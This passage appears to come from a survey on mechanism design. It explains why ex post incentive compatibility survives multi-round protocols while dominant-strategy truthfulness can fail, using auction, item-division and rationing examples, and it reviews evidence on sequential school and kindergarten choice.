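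### Dividing a set of items

Rubinstein and colleagues show both the failure and a repair in a problem without payments. In the smallest interesting version, Alice and Bob must divide four items, A, B, C and D, so that each gets two. Alice cares about only one division. She might value the pair AB at 4, CD at 1, and every other pair at 0. The items can be split into two pairs in three ways, AB|CD, AC|BD and AD|BC, and for each split Bob values one pair at 5 and the other at 0. His type is the list of these three preferences.

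The rule maximises total value. It always uses the split that Alice cares about, gives Bob the pair that he values at 5, and gives Alice the other pair. Their total is then 9 or 6, while any other division yields at most 5. The direct mechanism is DSIC without payments because Bob gets 5, the most he can get, and Alice gets 4 or 1 depending on Bob's list, but 0 if she names a different split.

With many items, the direct mechanism is impractical because Bob's list is too long. Twenty items can be split into halves in 92,378 ways, so he has to send 92,378 bits, and the rule uses only one of them. The obvious remedy is to let Alice speak first. She names her favourite half, Bob says which of the two halves he wants, and she gets the other. For 20 items this takes 19 bits.

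This protocol is EPIC, since an honest Bob's choice between AB and CD does not depend on which half Alice called her favourite. But it is not DSIC. Suppose Bob always claims the half that Alice names. If she honestly says AB, he takes it and leaves her with CD, which is worth 1 to her, whereas saying CD would get her AB, which is worth 4. Bob's plan is again a splice, because he acts like a Bob who prefers AB when she says AB and like a Bob who prefers CD when she says CD.

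The designer can repair the protocol by asking Alice to name only the split, AB|CD, without saying which side she prefers. Bob then chooses a side. He can still leave her with the worse pair, but whatever he does, she gets at least 1 if she names her true split and 0 if she names any other. Honesty is therefore dominant, through the first of Qiu's two protections. The repair also saves one bit, so 18 bits are enough for 20 items.

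Rubinstein and colleagues explain that the repaired protocol would still be DSIC even if the right choice for Bob depended on which half Alice prefers. Bob could send two answers, one for each case, and would be committed to both without being able to adjust them to her actual preference.

### Two copies of the repaired protocol

Suppose Alice and Bob must also divide a second lot of four items, E, F, G and H, and they use the repaired protocol, which is DSIC for one lot, for both lots. Alice values EF at 4, GH at 1 and every other pair at 0. Bob has a separate list of values for this lot, and each of them adds up their values across the two lots.

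In the parallel version, Alice names a split for each lot and Bob then chooses a side in each. Suppose Bob plans to take AB and EF if she names AB|CD and EF|GH, but to take CD if she names AB|CD with any other split of the second lot. If Alice truthfully names AB|CD and EF|GH, she gets the worse pair in both lots. If she lies about the second lot, she gives up that lot but gets her favourite pair, AB, in the first.

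| | Alice names AB\|CD and EF\|GH (honest) | Alice names AB\|CD and EG\|FH |
|---|---|---|
| First lot | CD, worth 1 | AB, worth 4 |
| Second lot | GH, worth 1 | EG or FH, worth 0 |
| Total | 2 | 4 |

With a single lot, a false split left Alice with nothing, and Bob had nothing left to reward her with. When there are two lots, she can lie about one without losing the other, and Bob can raise her payoff on that other lot from 1 to 4. This gain of 3 exceeds the 1 she gives up by lying.

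Running the protocol for one lot after the other does not solve the problem. Bob's choice in the first lot is now final before Alice says anything about the second, but he can still base his choice in the second lot on what she said about the first. If she is honest throughout, he again leaves her with CD and GH, worth 2 in total. If she begins with the false split AC|BD, she gets nothing from the first lot, but when she then names EF|GH, he takes GH and she gets EF, which is worth 4.

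Both versions are EPIC, because an honest Bob uses his own list to choose in each lot and ignores what Alice said about the other lot. With 20 items in each lot, the parallel version takes 36 bits, while sending both of Bob's lists takes 184,756 bits. Rubinstein and colleagues build their exponential lower bound for DSIC protocols on this example.

### Why DSIC protocols do not always combine

Dominance in the second lot means that honesty is Alice's best choice there against any strategy Bob could use. It does not account for how her behavior in the first lot affects which strategy he chooses, so she has to weigh what she would lose by lying in the first lot against what she would gain in the second.

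Two one-round auctions that are each DSIC can form a protocol in which honesty is not dominant if the bids are published between them. Suppose a seller holds two sealed-bid second-price auctions in a row and publishes the bids after the first. Alice values each item at 8. Bob bids 1 in the first auction. In the second, he bids 10 if Alice bid 8 in the first, and 1 otherwise. If Alice is honest in both, she earns 7 and then 0. If she bids 9 in the first and 8 in the second, she earns 7 both times.

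A combination of EPIC protocols is still EPIC when, as here, values add up across the parts and each part has its own types, because honest participants do not let one part influence how they act in another.

A combination of DSIC protocols is also DSIC under the same conditions, if nobody can carry information from one part to another. If Bob divided only the first lot with Alice, and someone who had seen none of their messages divided the second with her, neither could reward her for lying to the other. Each lot would again be divided by a single copy of the repaired protocol, so honesty would be dominant in both.

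When the same Bob takes part in both lots, a designer can still restore dominance by changing the order of the messages. Rubinstein and colleagues observe that once Bob's entire list for the first lot is known, the repaired protocol can safely handle the second lot, provided Alice names her split of the first lot only at the end. Her result in the first lot then depends only on her last message and a list that Bob can no longer change, so she has nothing to gain by lying in the second lot. But this order requires Bob to begin with the long message that the protocol was meant to avoid, which is 92,378 bits when each lot has 20 items.

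## What a protocol always keeps: truth-telling as an ex post equilibrium

Bob's replies made lying worthwhile for Alice in both the serial auction and the division of items, but both protocols are still EPIC. In general, if a rule with its payments is strategy-proof, every pruned deterministic protocol that implements the rule with those payments is EPIC, regardless of how many rounds it has or what the participants see of each other's messages.

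### From an end point back to a type

*The communication cost of selfishness* (Fadel and Segal, 2009) supplies the main tool for the proof, which is to look at the combinations of types that lead to each point of the game tree. Suppose Alice and Bob have whole-number values from 0 to 10. An auctioneer asks Alice whether hers is at least 5 and then asks Bob whether his is at least 7. If Alice says yes and Bob says no, her value is one of the six numbers from 5 to 10 and his is one of the seven from 0 to 6. All 42 pairs lead to this point. They form a product set, which means that the set combines each of her possible values with each of his. The pairs in which both have the same value do not form a product set, so no protocol has a point that exactly those pairs lead to.

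Every point in a protocol has a product set. At the start all combinations are possible. At any later point, the message a participant sends depends only on that participant's type, since the history up to there is fixed, so each message shortens only the sender's list. If $T_i(\ell)$ is the list of $i$'s types that remain at end point $\ell$, the combinations that lead there are exactly

$$T_1(\ell) \times T_2(\ell) \times \dots \times T_n(\ell).$$

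Now let participant $i$ have type $t_i$ and deviate in any way, while the others have types $t_{-i}$ and follow the protocol. Play stops at some end point $\ell$. Because the others followed their prescriptions, their types are still on their lists at $\ell$. Because the protocol is pruned, some combination of types leads to $\ell$, so $i$'s list is not empty. For any type $r$ on that list, $(r, t_{-i})$ also leads to $\ell$, because the set of type combinations that lead there is a product. Since the protocol implements the rule, the outcome at $\ell$ is $f(r, t_{-i})$ and $i$ pays $p_i(r, t_{-i})$.

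The deviation has therefore given $i$ exactly what a report of $r$ would have given in the direct mechanism. Let $W(r, t_{-i})$ be the utility that $i$, whose true type is $t_i$, gets in the direct mechanism by reporting $r$ when the others report $t_{-i}$. Strategy-proofness implies that

$$W(r, t_{-i}) \le W(t_i, t_{-i}),$$

and the right side is what $i$ gets by following the protocol, which completes the proof. Together with the revelation principle, it shows that a pruned protocol that implements a rule with its payments is EPIC if and only if the rule with those payments is strategy-proof. (With interdependent values, the same proof works if the direct mechanism is EPIC.)

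The proof does not extend to dominance because it needs the same $t_{-i}$ on both sides of the inequality. If Bob splices his replies, he acts like one type after Alice's honest message and like another after a false one, so the two sides have different $t_{-i}$.

The deviator, however, may react to everything he observes. In the serial auction, Bob could bid 10 if Alice has bid 5 or less, and 1 otherwise. An honest Bob would not do this, whatever his value, but if Alice bids 3 he gets what an honest Bob with a value of 10 would get, and if she bids 8 he gets what one with a value of 1 would get. The type $r$ he imitates depends on Alice's type, but a strategy-proof rule makes every $r$ unprofitable against every $t_{-i}$, so he gains nothing by choosing $r$ late.

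Fadel and Segal prove that if two protocols differ only in what the participants see, either both are EPIC or neither is. The designer of an EPIC protocol can therefore publish every message and the protocol will still be EPIC. Bayesian incentive compatibility can fail when participants see more, as Myerson's example of the seller who learns the buyer's report showed.

### Why the protocol has to find the payments

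A protocol that finds only the outcome has no such guarantee, even if suitable payments would make the rule strategy-proof. In an example from Fadel and Segal, Alice values an item at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Bob values it at any number from 0 to 5. Alice announces her value, and Bob then says which of them should get the item. If both are honest, it always goes to the one who values it more. But Alice's payment can depend only on her announcement and on who gets the item.

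No such payments make the protocol EPIC. If Bob's value is 0.5, Alice wins whatever she announces, so the price of winning can't depend on her announcement, or she would choose the cheapest one. If his value is 4.5, she always loses, so what she pays when she loses can't depend on her announcement either. Winning therefore costs her some fixed amount $P$ more than losing. If $P$ is below 3, then when Alice's value is 3 and Bob's is 3.5, she gains by announcing 4 and winning. If $P$ is above 2, then when her value is 2 and Bob's is 1.5, she gains by announcing 1 and losing. Every $P$ is below 3, above 2, or both.

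Under the second-price rule, Alice would pay Bob's value, but in this protocol nobody except Bob learns it. The designer can instead ask Bob for the lowest announcement by Alice that should beat him, and charge her that number if she wins. This makes Bob's answer longer. For some other rules, finding the payments takes exponentially more communication than finding the outcome.

The designer can check whether suitable payments exist for a given protocol by comparing its end points in pairs. If the same types of the other participants could lead to both end points, any type of Alice that reaches one by following the protocol honestly must not prefer the other. These conditions are linear inequalities in the payments, which standard software can solve. In a one-round protocol, a solution always exists if the rule is strategy-proof with some payments. Fadel and Segal construct one by choosing,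 for each message, one type that sends it, and charging participants what they would pay under the rule if they had the chosen types.

The original short protocol is enough if the designer only needs honesty to be Alice's best choice on average. Suppose Bob's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 5, and Alice pays half of her announcement $k$ if she wins, which is the average of Bob's possible values below $k$. If her value is $v$, her expected profit is $\tfrac{k}{5}(v - \tfrac{k}{2})$, which is highest at $k = v$. She therefore has a reason to be honest, but only as long as she believes this distribution and knows nothing more about Bob's value. If she found out that it was 0.5, she would announce 1 and pay 0.5.

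### Contradictory answers

A protocol can compute the correct outcome and payments when everyone is honest and still fail to be EPIC, if a participant can combine answers that no honest type would combine. Suppose Alice's value is 3, 6 or 9, Bob's is 5 or 7, and a second-price auction runs in three steps. Alice says whether her value is below 5, Bob states his value, and Alice says whether hers is above 7. The protocol sets Alice's payment to 0 if she says "below 5", since she cannot win with such a value, and awards her the item if she says "above 7", since she cannot lose with such a value. Alice can therefore get the item for free by giving both answers.

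| Alice's answers | Her type if honest | Result if Bob's value is 5 | Result if Bob's value is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5, not above 7 | 3 | Loses, pays 0 | Loses, pays 0 |
| Not below 5, not above 7 | 6 | Wins, pays 5 | Loses, pays 0 |
| Not below 5, above 7 | 9 | Wins, pays 5 | Wins, pays 7 |
| Below 5, above 7 | None | Wins, pays 0 | Wins, pays 0 |

The first three rows are the second-price rule, so the protocol implements it. But whatever her type, Alice does best by contradicting herself, even against an honest Bob. With a value of 9, she would earn 9 instead of 4 or 2. The proof fails here because Alice's list of types at these end points is empty, so no $r$ exists whose report would have led to the same result.

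The designer can prune the protocol by not asking Alice the last question after she has said "below 5". Or the designer can ask it and, if her answer contradicts the earlier one, ignore that answer and treat her as a bidder with a value of 3. Either way, all her possible results are in the first three rows, and the protocol is EPIC.

Pruning keeps a message at a point only if some type that honestly reaches that point would send it there. If Alice's value is 9, her complete strategy also specifies an answer at the point after "below 5", perhaps "above 7". But she never reaches that point if she is honest, so her answer there is no reason to keep the branch.

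Ascending auctions can have the same defect. The Brown University lecture notes *EPIC Ascending Auctions* (2025) describe one in which a favoured bidder who declines a price but accepts the next one wins immediately at the price they declined. An honest bidder who has declined a price never accepts a higher one, so honest bidding leads to the second-price result, to within one price step. But the favoured bidder would do better to decline the opening price of zero and accept the next price, which wins them the item for free.

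The notes also give a condition for auctions that are not pruned. If honest bidding leads to the VCG result, the auction is EPIC as long as a bidder facing honest rivals cannot do better than honesty by using a strategy that matches no type. Checking this can be a substantial part of designing an auction. In Brown University's analysis of several parallel ascending auctions, comparing honesty with the honest strategies of other types covers ordinary lies, but contradictory bids need a separate argument.

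Pruning also matters when a designer uses one protocol to find the outcome and another to find the payments, as Rubinstein and colleagues do to obtain EPIC protocols. Suppose one sealed-bid round decides who wins and a second calculates what each bidder owes. Alice, who values the item at 8, could bid 8 in the first round and 0 in the second. If Bob bids 5 both times, she wins the item but owes nothing, because the second round treats her as a bidder with a value of 0, who would have lost. The combined protocol is EPIC only if the designer removes or corrects such inconsistent pairs of bids.

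Dobzinski and colleagues prove that pruning a protocol, which means deleting the messages that no type sends, preserves any dominant strategies it already has. Truthful play remains available to every type, and, as in the proof of the revelation principle, it stays dominant because each player has fewer alternatives and faces fewer strategies from the others. Pruning also does not increase the amount of communication. To prove that no DSIC protocol with low communication exists for some rule, it is therefore enough to consider pruned protocols.

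### Coins that come up too early

Some rules use chance, and they can be truthful in two senses. A rule may be strategy-proof for every result of the coin tosses, so that participants would report honestly even if they knew the result in advance. Or it may be truthful only on average, for participants who do not yet know the result. Suppose a seller offers an item to Alice, who values it at either 4 or 10, and tosses a fair coin. Here are two possible rules:

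| Rule and coin | Alice reports 4 | Alice reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A, heads | Gets the item for 4 | Gets the item for 6 |
| Rule A, tails | Gets nothing | Gets the item for 6 |
| Rule B, heads | Gets the item for 4 | Gets the item for 4 |
| Rule B, tails | Gets nothing | Gets the item for 8 |

For any given report, Alice has the same chance of getting the item and the same average payment under both rules. If her value is 10, she earns 4 on average by reporting honestly and 3 by reporting 4. If her value is 4, she earns 0 by reporting honestly and would lose money on average by reporting 10. Honesty is therefore optimal under either rule if the seller tosses the coin after she reports.

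If the seller announces the result of the coin flip first, only Rule B remains truthful. Under Rule A, an Alice with a value of 10 reports 4 when the coin shows heads and saves 2. She is honest when it shows tails, and her average profit rises from 4 to 5. Rule A violates the taxation principle on heads because it offers the same item at two prices. Under Rule B, she faces a single price, either 4 or 8, and has no reason to lie in either case.

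The inheritance theorem extends to rules like B. Fixing the coin tosses leaves a deterministic protocol for a strategy-proof rule, and if that protocol is pruned for every result of the tosses, it is EPIC for every result. The designer can then reveal the tosses at any time. Under a rule that is truthful only on average, lying can become profitable if the result of a toss becomes known while a participant still has messages to send.

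Rubinstein and Zhao (2021), in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions*, study a seller who offers a buyer a menu of winning probabilities at different prices. In their simplified example, which leaves out payments, the buyer sends the chosen probability $p$ one binary digit at a time. The seller draws a random number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and hands over the item if $p > \tau$. The protocol stops at the first digit where the two numbers differ, because that digit shows which is larger. For $p = 1/3$, which is 0.010101… in binary, the buyer can win only at even-numbered digits, with probability 1/4 at the second, 1/16 at the fourth, and so on, for a total of 1/3. The buyer sends two digits on average.

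A buyer who is asked for another digit learns that $\tau$ has matched all the digits so far. This cannot help the buyer cheat, because the protocol can continue in only one way. Any plan, honest or not, therefore produces a single stream of digits, which fixes the buyer's probability of winning. But if the seller disclosed $\tau$ at the start, the buyer could pick the cheapest probability above it. The full protocol determines the payment in the same way, as a chance of paying a large fixed sum. As a consistency check, if only one next digit would fit any option on the menu, the protocol continues as if the buyer had sent that digit.

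All this depends on who generates the random bits. Rubinstein and Zhao suggest a trusted seller or intermediary, a cryptographic protocol, or a public source such as the weather, provided that it supplies new and unpredictable bits at each step. They distinguish trusting such a source from trusting an estimate of other people's values and behavior, as Bayesian mechanisms with several participants require.

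### What participants have to trust

In an EPIC protocol with private values, Alice only has to trust that each of the others behaves throughout as some single type would, even if it isn't their true type. If Bob values an item at 2 but bids 9 whatever happens, she should still bid her own value, as she would against an honest Bob with a value of 9.

There are good reasons to regard this guarantee as enough. It doesn't depend on secrecy or on anyone's estimate of probabilities, and many of the strategies it leaves out would hurt the people who used them. In the serial auction, if Bob values the item at 9 and bids 1 after Alice has bid 3, he gives up a profit of 6. Fadel and Segal do not require dominance in their main analysis and remark that even the simplest protocols with several rounds would violate it.

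The objection is that a small doubt about the others' behaviour can make it better to lie. Suppose Alice values the item at 8 in the serial auction and wins ties. She believes that Bob is probably honest, with a value equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, but that with probability $q$ he follows the plan of answering a bid of 8 with 9 and every other bid with 1. If she bids 9 instead of 8, she does worse only against an honest Bob with a value of 9, when she wins and pays 1 more than the item is worth to her. She therefore loses 0.1 on average if Bob is honest, but gains 7 if he follows the plan. Overbidding is better when $7q > 0.1(1 - q)$, that is, when $q$ is more than about 1.4%.

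Alice would need a reason to fear this plan in particular, since Bob could just as well have one that punishes a bid of 9. She might have such a reason if Bob wants to harm her or has colluded with someone else. But Bob does not have to be malicious or irrational to reply in a way that matches no type, because once Alice has bid more than the item is worth to him, he loses nothing by bidding 1.

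## When later participants are rational: sequential reporting of preferences

Alice can have a strict reason to lie even when everyone who speaks after her is rational, as Schummer and Velez (2019) show in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*.

They study protocols in which participants publicly report their types one after another, and the designer then applies a strategy-proof rule to the reports. They define rational play as sequential equilibrium, which requires that at every point in the game tree, including points nobody expects to reach, each participant sends a message that is best on average given their beliefs and the others' strategies. Beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. After a message that nobody was expected to send, beliefs must be the limit of what participants would infer if everyone occasionally made mistakes and those mistakes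 became ever rarer.

For every strategy-proof rule, honest reporting by everyone is one such equilibrium. Schummer and Velez ask whether there are others with different results.

### A losing bidder who gives up

Suppose Alice bids first in a serial second-price auction, and Bob bids his value unless her bid exceeds it, in which case he gives up and bids 0. His reply is optimal after every bid she could make, since he loses nothing by giving up once her bid exceeds his value. He even has a reason to give up if bidding takes any effort or if he would rather not disclose his value.

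Alice now gains by bidding above her value so that Bob gives up. Suppose she values the item at 8 and Bob's value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. If she bids 8, she gets the item for free when his value is 7 or less and gains nothing otherwise, so her average gain is 5.6. If she bids 11, he always gives up and she gains 8.

A bid of 11 is also best for every other type of Alice, so the two strategies form an equilibrium in which she always wins and never pays. If her value is drawn in the same way as Bob's, then 45% of the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less. The seller receives nothing, whereas honest bids would bring in 3.85 on average.

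### Bossiness

Schummer and Velez trace the problem to what economists call bossiness. A rule is bossy if someone can misreport in a way that changes another person's welfare but not their own. The second-price rule is bossy because a losing bidder with a value of 5 can bid 0 and still lose, while the winner may pay less.

To define the opposite property exactly, fix everyone's true types $t$, and let $u_j(r, t_{-i})$ be participant $j$'s utility when $i$ reports $r$ and the others report honestly. A rule is non-bossy if, for all $i$, $t$ and $r$,

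$$u_i(r, t_{-i}) = u_i(t_i, t_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; u_j(r, t_{-i}) = u_j(t_i, t_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Several well-known strategy-proof rules are non-bossy. One is median voting, where each voter names a preferred level of something, such as a tax, and the median becomes the decision. If a voter who wants more than the median lies, the median either stays the same or falls, so a lie that does not hurt the voter does not change the decision for anyone else. Top trading cycles is another such rule. Each person starts with an object, or with priority for one, and people trade in cycles in which each gets the object they most want among those remaining.

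With two participants, honest reporting remains optimal under a non-bossy strategy-proof rule. If Alice reports first and Bob second, any best reply by Bob gives him the same utility as an honest one, so by non-bossiness it gives Alice the same utility too. She can therefore act as if Bob were honest, and strategy-proofness then makes honesty optimal for her.

The same holds for any number of participants if they all know each other's types (complete information). Every equilibrium in which they act optimally at each point of the tree then gives each of them the utility they would have had if everyone had been honest. A 1997 theorem by Leslie Marx and Jeroen Swinkels implies this for rules that satisfy a stronger version of non-bossiness, and Schummer and Velez show that ordinary non-bossiness is enough.

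Under complete information, reporting in turn can remove bad equilibria. Suppose three voters want a tax of 4, 5 and 6 and report at the same time. If all three report 0, the median is 0, and this is an equilibrium because no single voter can change it. If they report in turn and the first reports 0, the second can report 5. The third, who wants 6, then does best by reporting 5 or more, and the tax is 5, as it would be if all three were honest. Schummer and Velez cite a 2007 result by Saijo and colleagues that, with simultaneous reports and complete information, a strategy-proof, non-bossy rule avoids such equilibria only if it meets a further condition, which few rules do.

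### How an honest report can mislead

With three or more participants who do not know each other's types, non-bossiness is no longer enough. Schummer and Velez demonstrate this with the uniform rationing rule, which divides a fixed amount $\Omega$ of some good among people who each have an ideal quantity, or peak. Someone with peak $p_i$ who receives $x_i$ has utility $-|p_i - x_i|$, so too much is as bad as too little. The rule is

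$$x_i = \begin{cases} \min(p_i, \lambda) & \text{if the peaks add up to at least } \Omega, \\ \max(p_i, \lambda) & \text{if they add up to less,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the shares add up to $\Omega$. In a shortage, everyone gets the same share except those who want less than that, who get their peak. In a surplus, everyone has to take the same share except those who want more, who again get their peak.

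The rule is strategy-proof. In a shortage, for example, people who get less than they want cannot get more by exaggerating, because their share is capped at $\lambda$. The rule is also non-bossy, because a false report that leaves one person's share unchanged leaves the same remainder for the others, who divide it as before.

In the example, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan divide 4 units and announce their peaks in that order, each hearing the earlier announcements. Only six combinations of peaks can occur, and they are equally likely:

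| Peaks of Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan | Shares if all are honest | Shares in the untruthful equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2.5, 1, 0, 0 | 2.5, 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5, 1, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2.5, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2.5, 1, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |

Bob's peak is unrelated to the others', but Alice's peak determines Carol's and Dan's. If she wants 2, they each want 2, and if she wants 2.5 or 3, they want nothing.

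In the untruthful equilibrium, everyone reports their true peak with two exceptions. Alice reports 2.5 if her peak is 3, and if she did report 3, Bob would report 2 whatever his own peak.

Suppose Alice's peak is 3, Bob's is 1, and she honestly reports 3. Bob did not expect this report from any type of Alice, so he has to guess what it means. He concludes that her peak is really 2, and therefore that Carol and Dan want 2 units each. If he were right, the good would be so scarce that he would get 1 unit after any report of 1 or more. Reporting 2 therefore seems to leave his allotment unchanged and, since the rule is non-bossy, everyone else's too.

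But Carol and Dan want nothing, so the reports are 3, 2, 0 and 0, and Alice and Bob get 2 units each. That is one unit less than Alice wants and one more than Bob wants. If Bob had reported his true peak of 1, both would have received what they wanted.

Alice foresees all this when she chooses her report:

| Bob's peak | Alice's share if she reports 3 | Alice's share if she reports 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
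| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Her peak is 3, so she falls short by 1 unit if she reports honestly and by 0.75 on average if she reports 2.5. She therefore strictly prefers to lie. When Bob's peak is 1, her lie also leaves Carol and Dan each with a quarter of a unit they do not want.

Bob's strategy is a splice of the kind that breaks dominance in the serial auction. His peak is 1, and he acts accordingly after a report of 2.5, but after a report of 3 he acts as if his peak were 2. He is choosing what is best for him given a mistaken belief, not acting out of malice or carelessness.

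In their online appendix, Schummer and Velez test whether Bob's belief is reasonable, using standard criteria for what a listener may infer from an unexpected message. Under these criteria, the listener considers which types had something to gain, or least to lose, by sending it. An Alice with a peak of 2 gets 1 unit whether she reports 2 or 3, so she loses nothing by exaggerating. Given Bob's reply, an Alice with a peak of 2.5 or 3 would do strictly worse by reporting 3 than by reporting 2.5. Bob therefore attributes the report to the only type that it does not hurt, and the equilibrium passes the tests.

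### Unknown speakers

In Example 1, Bob's mistake depends on the close link between Alice's type and those of Carol and Dan. Schummer and Velez's second example shows that independent types do not solve the problem if participants report in random order and hear the earlier reports without learning who made them. A similar situation arises when a planner regularly publishes totals of the preferences received so far.

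Four people now divide 8 units. Alice, Bob and Carol almost always have a peak of 2.5, and occasionally 2.9 or 3. Dan almost always wants nothing, but occasionally wants 2 or 3. In the equilibrium, nobody who speaks first ever reports 3. If someone did, each of Alice, Bob and Carol who had not made the report would assume that Dan had. They would then believe that the three people left to report were Alice, Bob and Carol, who all want at least 2.5 units, so each would expect a share of 2 after any report of 2 or more. Those who hear only 3s therefore report 3 as well.

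Suppose Alice speaks first and has a peak of 3. If she reports 2.9, the others are honest and she almost always gets 2.9 units. If she reports 3, the others may exaggerate until Dan speaks, and his honest report of 0 comes too late to change the reports made before his. She then gets about 2.67, 2.75 or 3 units, depending on when Dan's turn comes. On average she falls 0.19 short of her peak, compared with 0.1 if she reports 2.9, so she again strictly prefers to lie.

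### When truthful outcomes return

In both examples, a participant becomes certain of something false about the people who have yet to speak. Schummer and Velez prove that ruling this out is sufficient. For a fixed order of speakers, they require the combinations of types that can occur to form a product set, a condition they call Cartesian support. If the rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, two results follow:

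- In every sequential equilibrium, all participants get the utilities that they would get if everyone were honest (Theorem 1).
- In every sequential equilibrium, honesty is a best choice for each participant, given the others' strategies (Theorem 2).

Theorem 1 alone would allow equilibria in which a participant has to lie to get the utility they would have had if everyone were honest, but Theorem 2 rules these out.

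The proof of Theorem 1 works backwards from the last speaker, who has heard everything. Any report that is best for this speaker is as good for them as the truth, and by non-bossiness it is as good as the truth for everyone else too. Earlier speakers can therefore treat the last speaker as honest. If some false report is as good on average for the next-to-last speaker as the truth, strategy-proofness implies that it cannot be better than the truth against any type of the last speaker, so it must be exactly as good against every type that the next-to-last speaker considers possible. Non-bossiness again extends this to everyone. The same argument applies to each earlier speaker in turn, back to the first.

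The step fails if the next-to-last speaker has ruled out the last speaker's actual type, as Bob rules out the possibility that Carol and Dan want nothing. When the possible combinations of types form a product set, no earlier report can lead a participant to rule out a type that a later speaker might have.

The condition requires that what some participants know about themselves never makes a type of another participant impossible, although it may make that type very unlikely. It holds if types are independent, and also if everyone's types are common knowledge, because a single combination is a product set. It fails in Example 1, where only six of the 24 combinations of individual peaks can occur. Schummer and Velez give two everyday cases where it fails. Bob may know that Alice and Carol are siblings or partners with identical preferences, without knowing what those preferences are, or he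 may know that they are competitors who want opposite things.

If reports are anonymous and the order is random, the requirements are stricter. All participants must have the same set of possible types, so that no report can reveal who made it. That excludes the second example, where only Dan can have a peak of 0. The rule must also be weakly anonymous, meaning that a participant's utility depends on which reports the others make but not on who makes which. Uniform rationing satisfies this, but top trading cycles generally does not, since Alice's chance of getting Bob's object can depend on whether Bob or Carol wants hers. The theorems then give no guarantee for top trading cycles, though they do not show that it fails.

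Schummer and Velez note that if the number of types is finite, almost every probability distribution satisfies the product condition. If the other 18 combinations in Example 1 had even a tiny probability, Bob could no longer be sure that Carol and Dan want 2 units each. He would then honestly report 1, because doing so would leave him no worse off if they did and would spare him an unwanted unit if they wanted nothing.

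However, his reason to do so may be very weak. If he thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Carol and Dan both want nothing, and otherwise expects them to want 2 each, his expected gain from honesty is a thousandth of a unit. The theorems assume that he acts on it. They also don't quantify the loss when the condition fails. It can be arbitrarily large, because multiplying all utilities in the examples by any positive number doesn't change the equilibria.

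Where the theorems apply, honesty is a best choice against whatever the others do in equilibrium. The protocol still need not be DSIC, because a last speaker who doesn't care about their own share can punish an earlier speaker for being honest.

### Families who see earlier choices

Schummer and Velez name two places where school authorities disclose earlier reports. In Wake County, North Carolina, parents could see aggregate information about the preferences others had already submitted. In various Estonian municipalities, a public website lists individual families' preferences for scarce kindergarten places. Disclosure can save families time because they need not compare schools they have no chance of getting into.

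The best evidence on what families do with the information comes from Wake County. Dur, Hammond and Morrill (2018), in *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms*, studied applications to the county's magnet schools, which offer special programmes and draw pupils from outside their own area. Families had two weeks in early 2014 to rank up to three schools on a website that showed how many applicants currently ranked each school first. They could return and change their ranking, and only the final one counted.

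About 63% of the applicants studied logged in more than once, and they were 9.6 percentage points more likely than the others to get one of the schools they had ranked. In a supplemental appendix, Dur and colleagues report a gap of 13.9 points between those who visited more than four times and those who visited once. Families who log in often may differ in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. Applicants who changed their first choice during the two weeks moved away from the most oversubscribed schools and from the least popular ones. These changes are more direct evidence that families reacted to the counts.

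These figures do not measure the loss of dominance, because Wake County's rule was not strategy-proof to begin with. The county used the Boston mechanism (Chen, Pereyra and Zhu 2025, *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions*), which immediately gives a school's places to those who rank it first. A family that ranks a popular school first and is rejected may therefore find its second choice already full. Ranking schools honestly can be a mistake even in a single round, and the counts helped families decide when not to do so.

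Disclosure may help students under a rule like this. *Sequential school choice* (Dur, Hammond and Kesten, 2021) compares the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance, a strategy-proof alternative in which schools hold applicants provisionally and reject them if others with higher priority apply later. It shows that if families submit in turn and see earlier choices, the Boston mechanism can have equilibria that are better for students than the result of honest reports under deferred acceptance. The information helps families avoid competing for the same places.

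Wake County later changed its rule, and by 2020 it assigned magnet places by deferred acceptance, according to Wu in *School Choice*. Harku, a municipality in Estonia, made a similar choice for its kindergartens in 2016. *Efficiency and fair access in Kindergarten allocation policy design* (Veski, Biró and colleagues, 2017) describes the redesign, which produces the same matching as family-proposing deferred acceptance and gives priority mainly to siblings and to children who live nearby. The market is small, with 152 families and 155 places in seven kindergartens, according to *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (2026).

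Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for families but bossy, so Schummer and Velez's theorems do not cover it. Suppose three kindergartens, X, Y and Z, have one place each. Alice prefers Y to X, Bob prefers X to Y, and Carol prefers X to Z. At X, Alice has priority over Carol and Carol over Bob, while at Y, Bob has priority over Alice. If Carol applies to X, she displaces Bob. He then applies to Y and displaces Alice, who applies to X and displaces Carol. Carol ends up at Z, and the other two get their second choices. If Carol ranks Z first instead, she still gets Z, but Alice and Bob both get their first choices.

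If Carol submits last and can see the other two rankings, she knows she cannot get into X. Like the losing bidder in the auction, she can then change what earlier participants get without making herself worse off, and she can base her choice on what they reported. A website that lists individual families' preferences gives her much of the information she needs, though she must also know the priorities. Veski and colleagues compare the efficiency and fairness of seven policy designs for Harku, but that comparison doesn't show whether families would react to a public list in this way.

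University admissions in Inner Mongolia show another way live information can change the result. Students are ranked by exam score, and each applies to one university at a time. For 11 hours they can change their application while a website updates the lowest score each university is currently accepting. Chen and colleagues explain that if students always applied to the best university that would still take them, and had enough time, the result would be the same as under deferred acceptance. In practice, more than 10% of students ended up without a place. More than 5% went unplaced even though their score was above the final threshold of a university they had applied to earlier that day. These students probably ran out of time to go back, so the failure can occur even if nobody lies or has a false belief about the others' preferences.

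## Public protocols in which one participant speaks at a time

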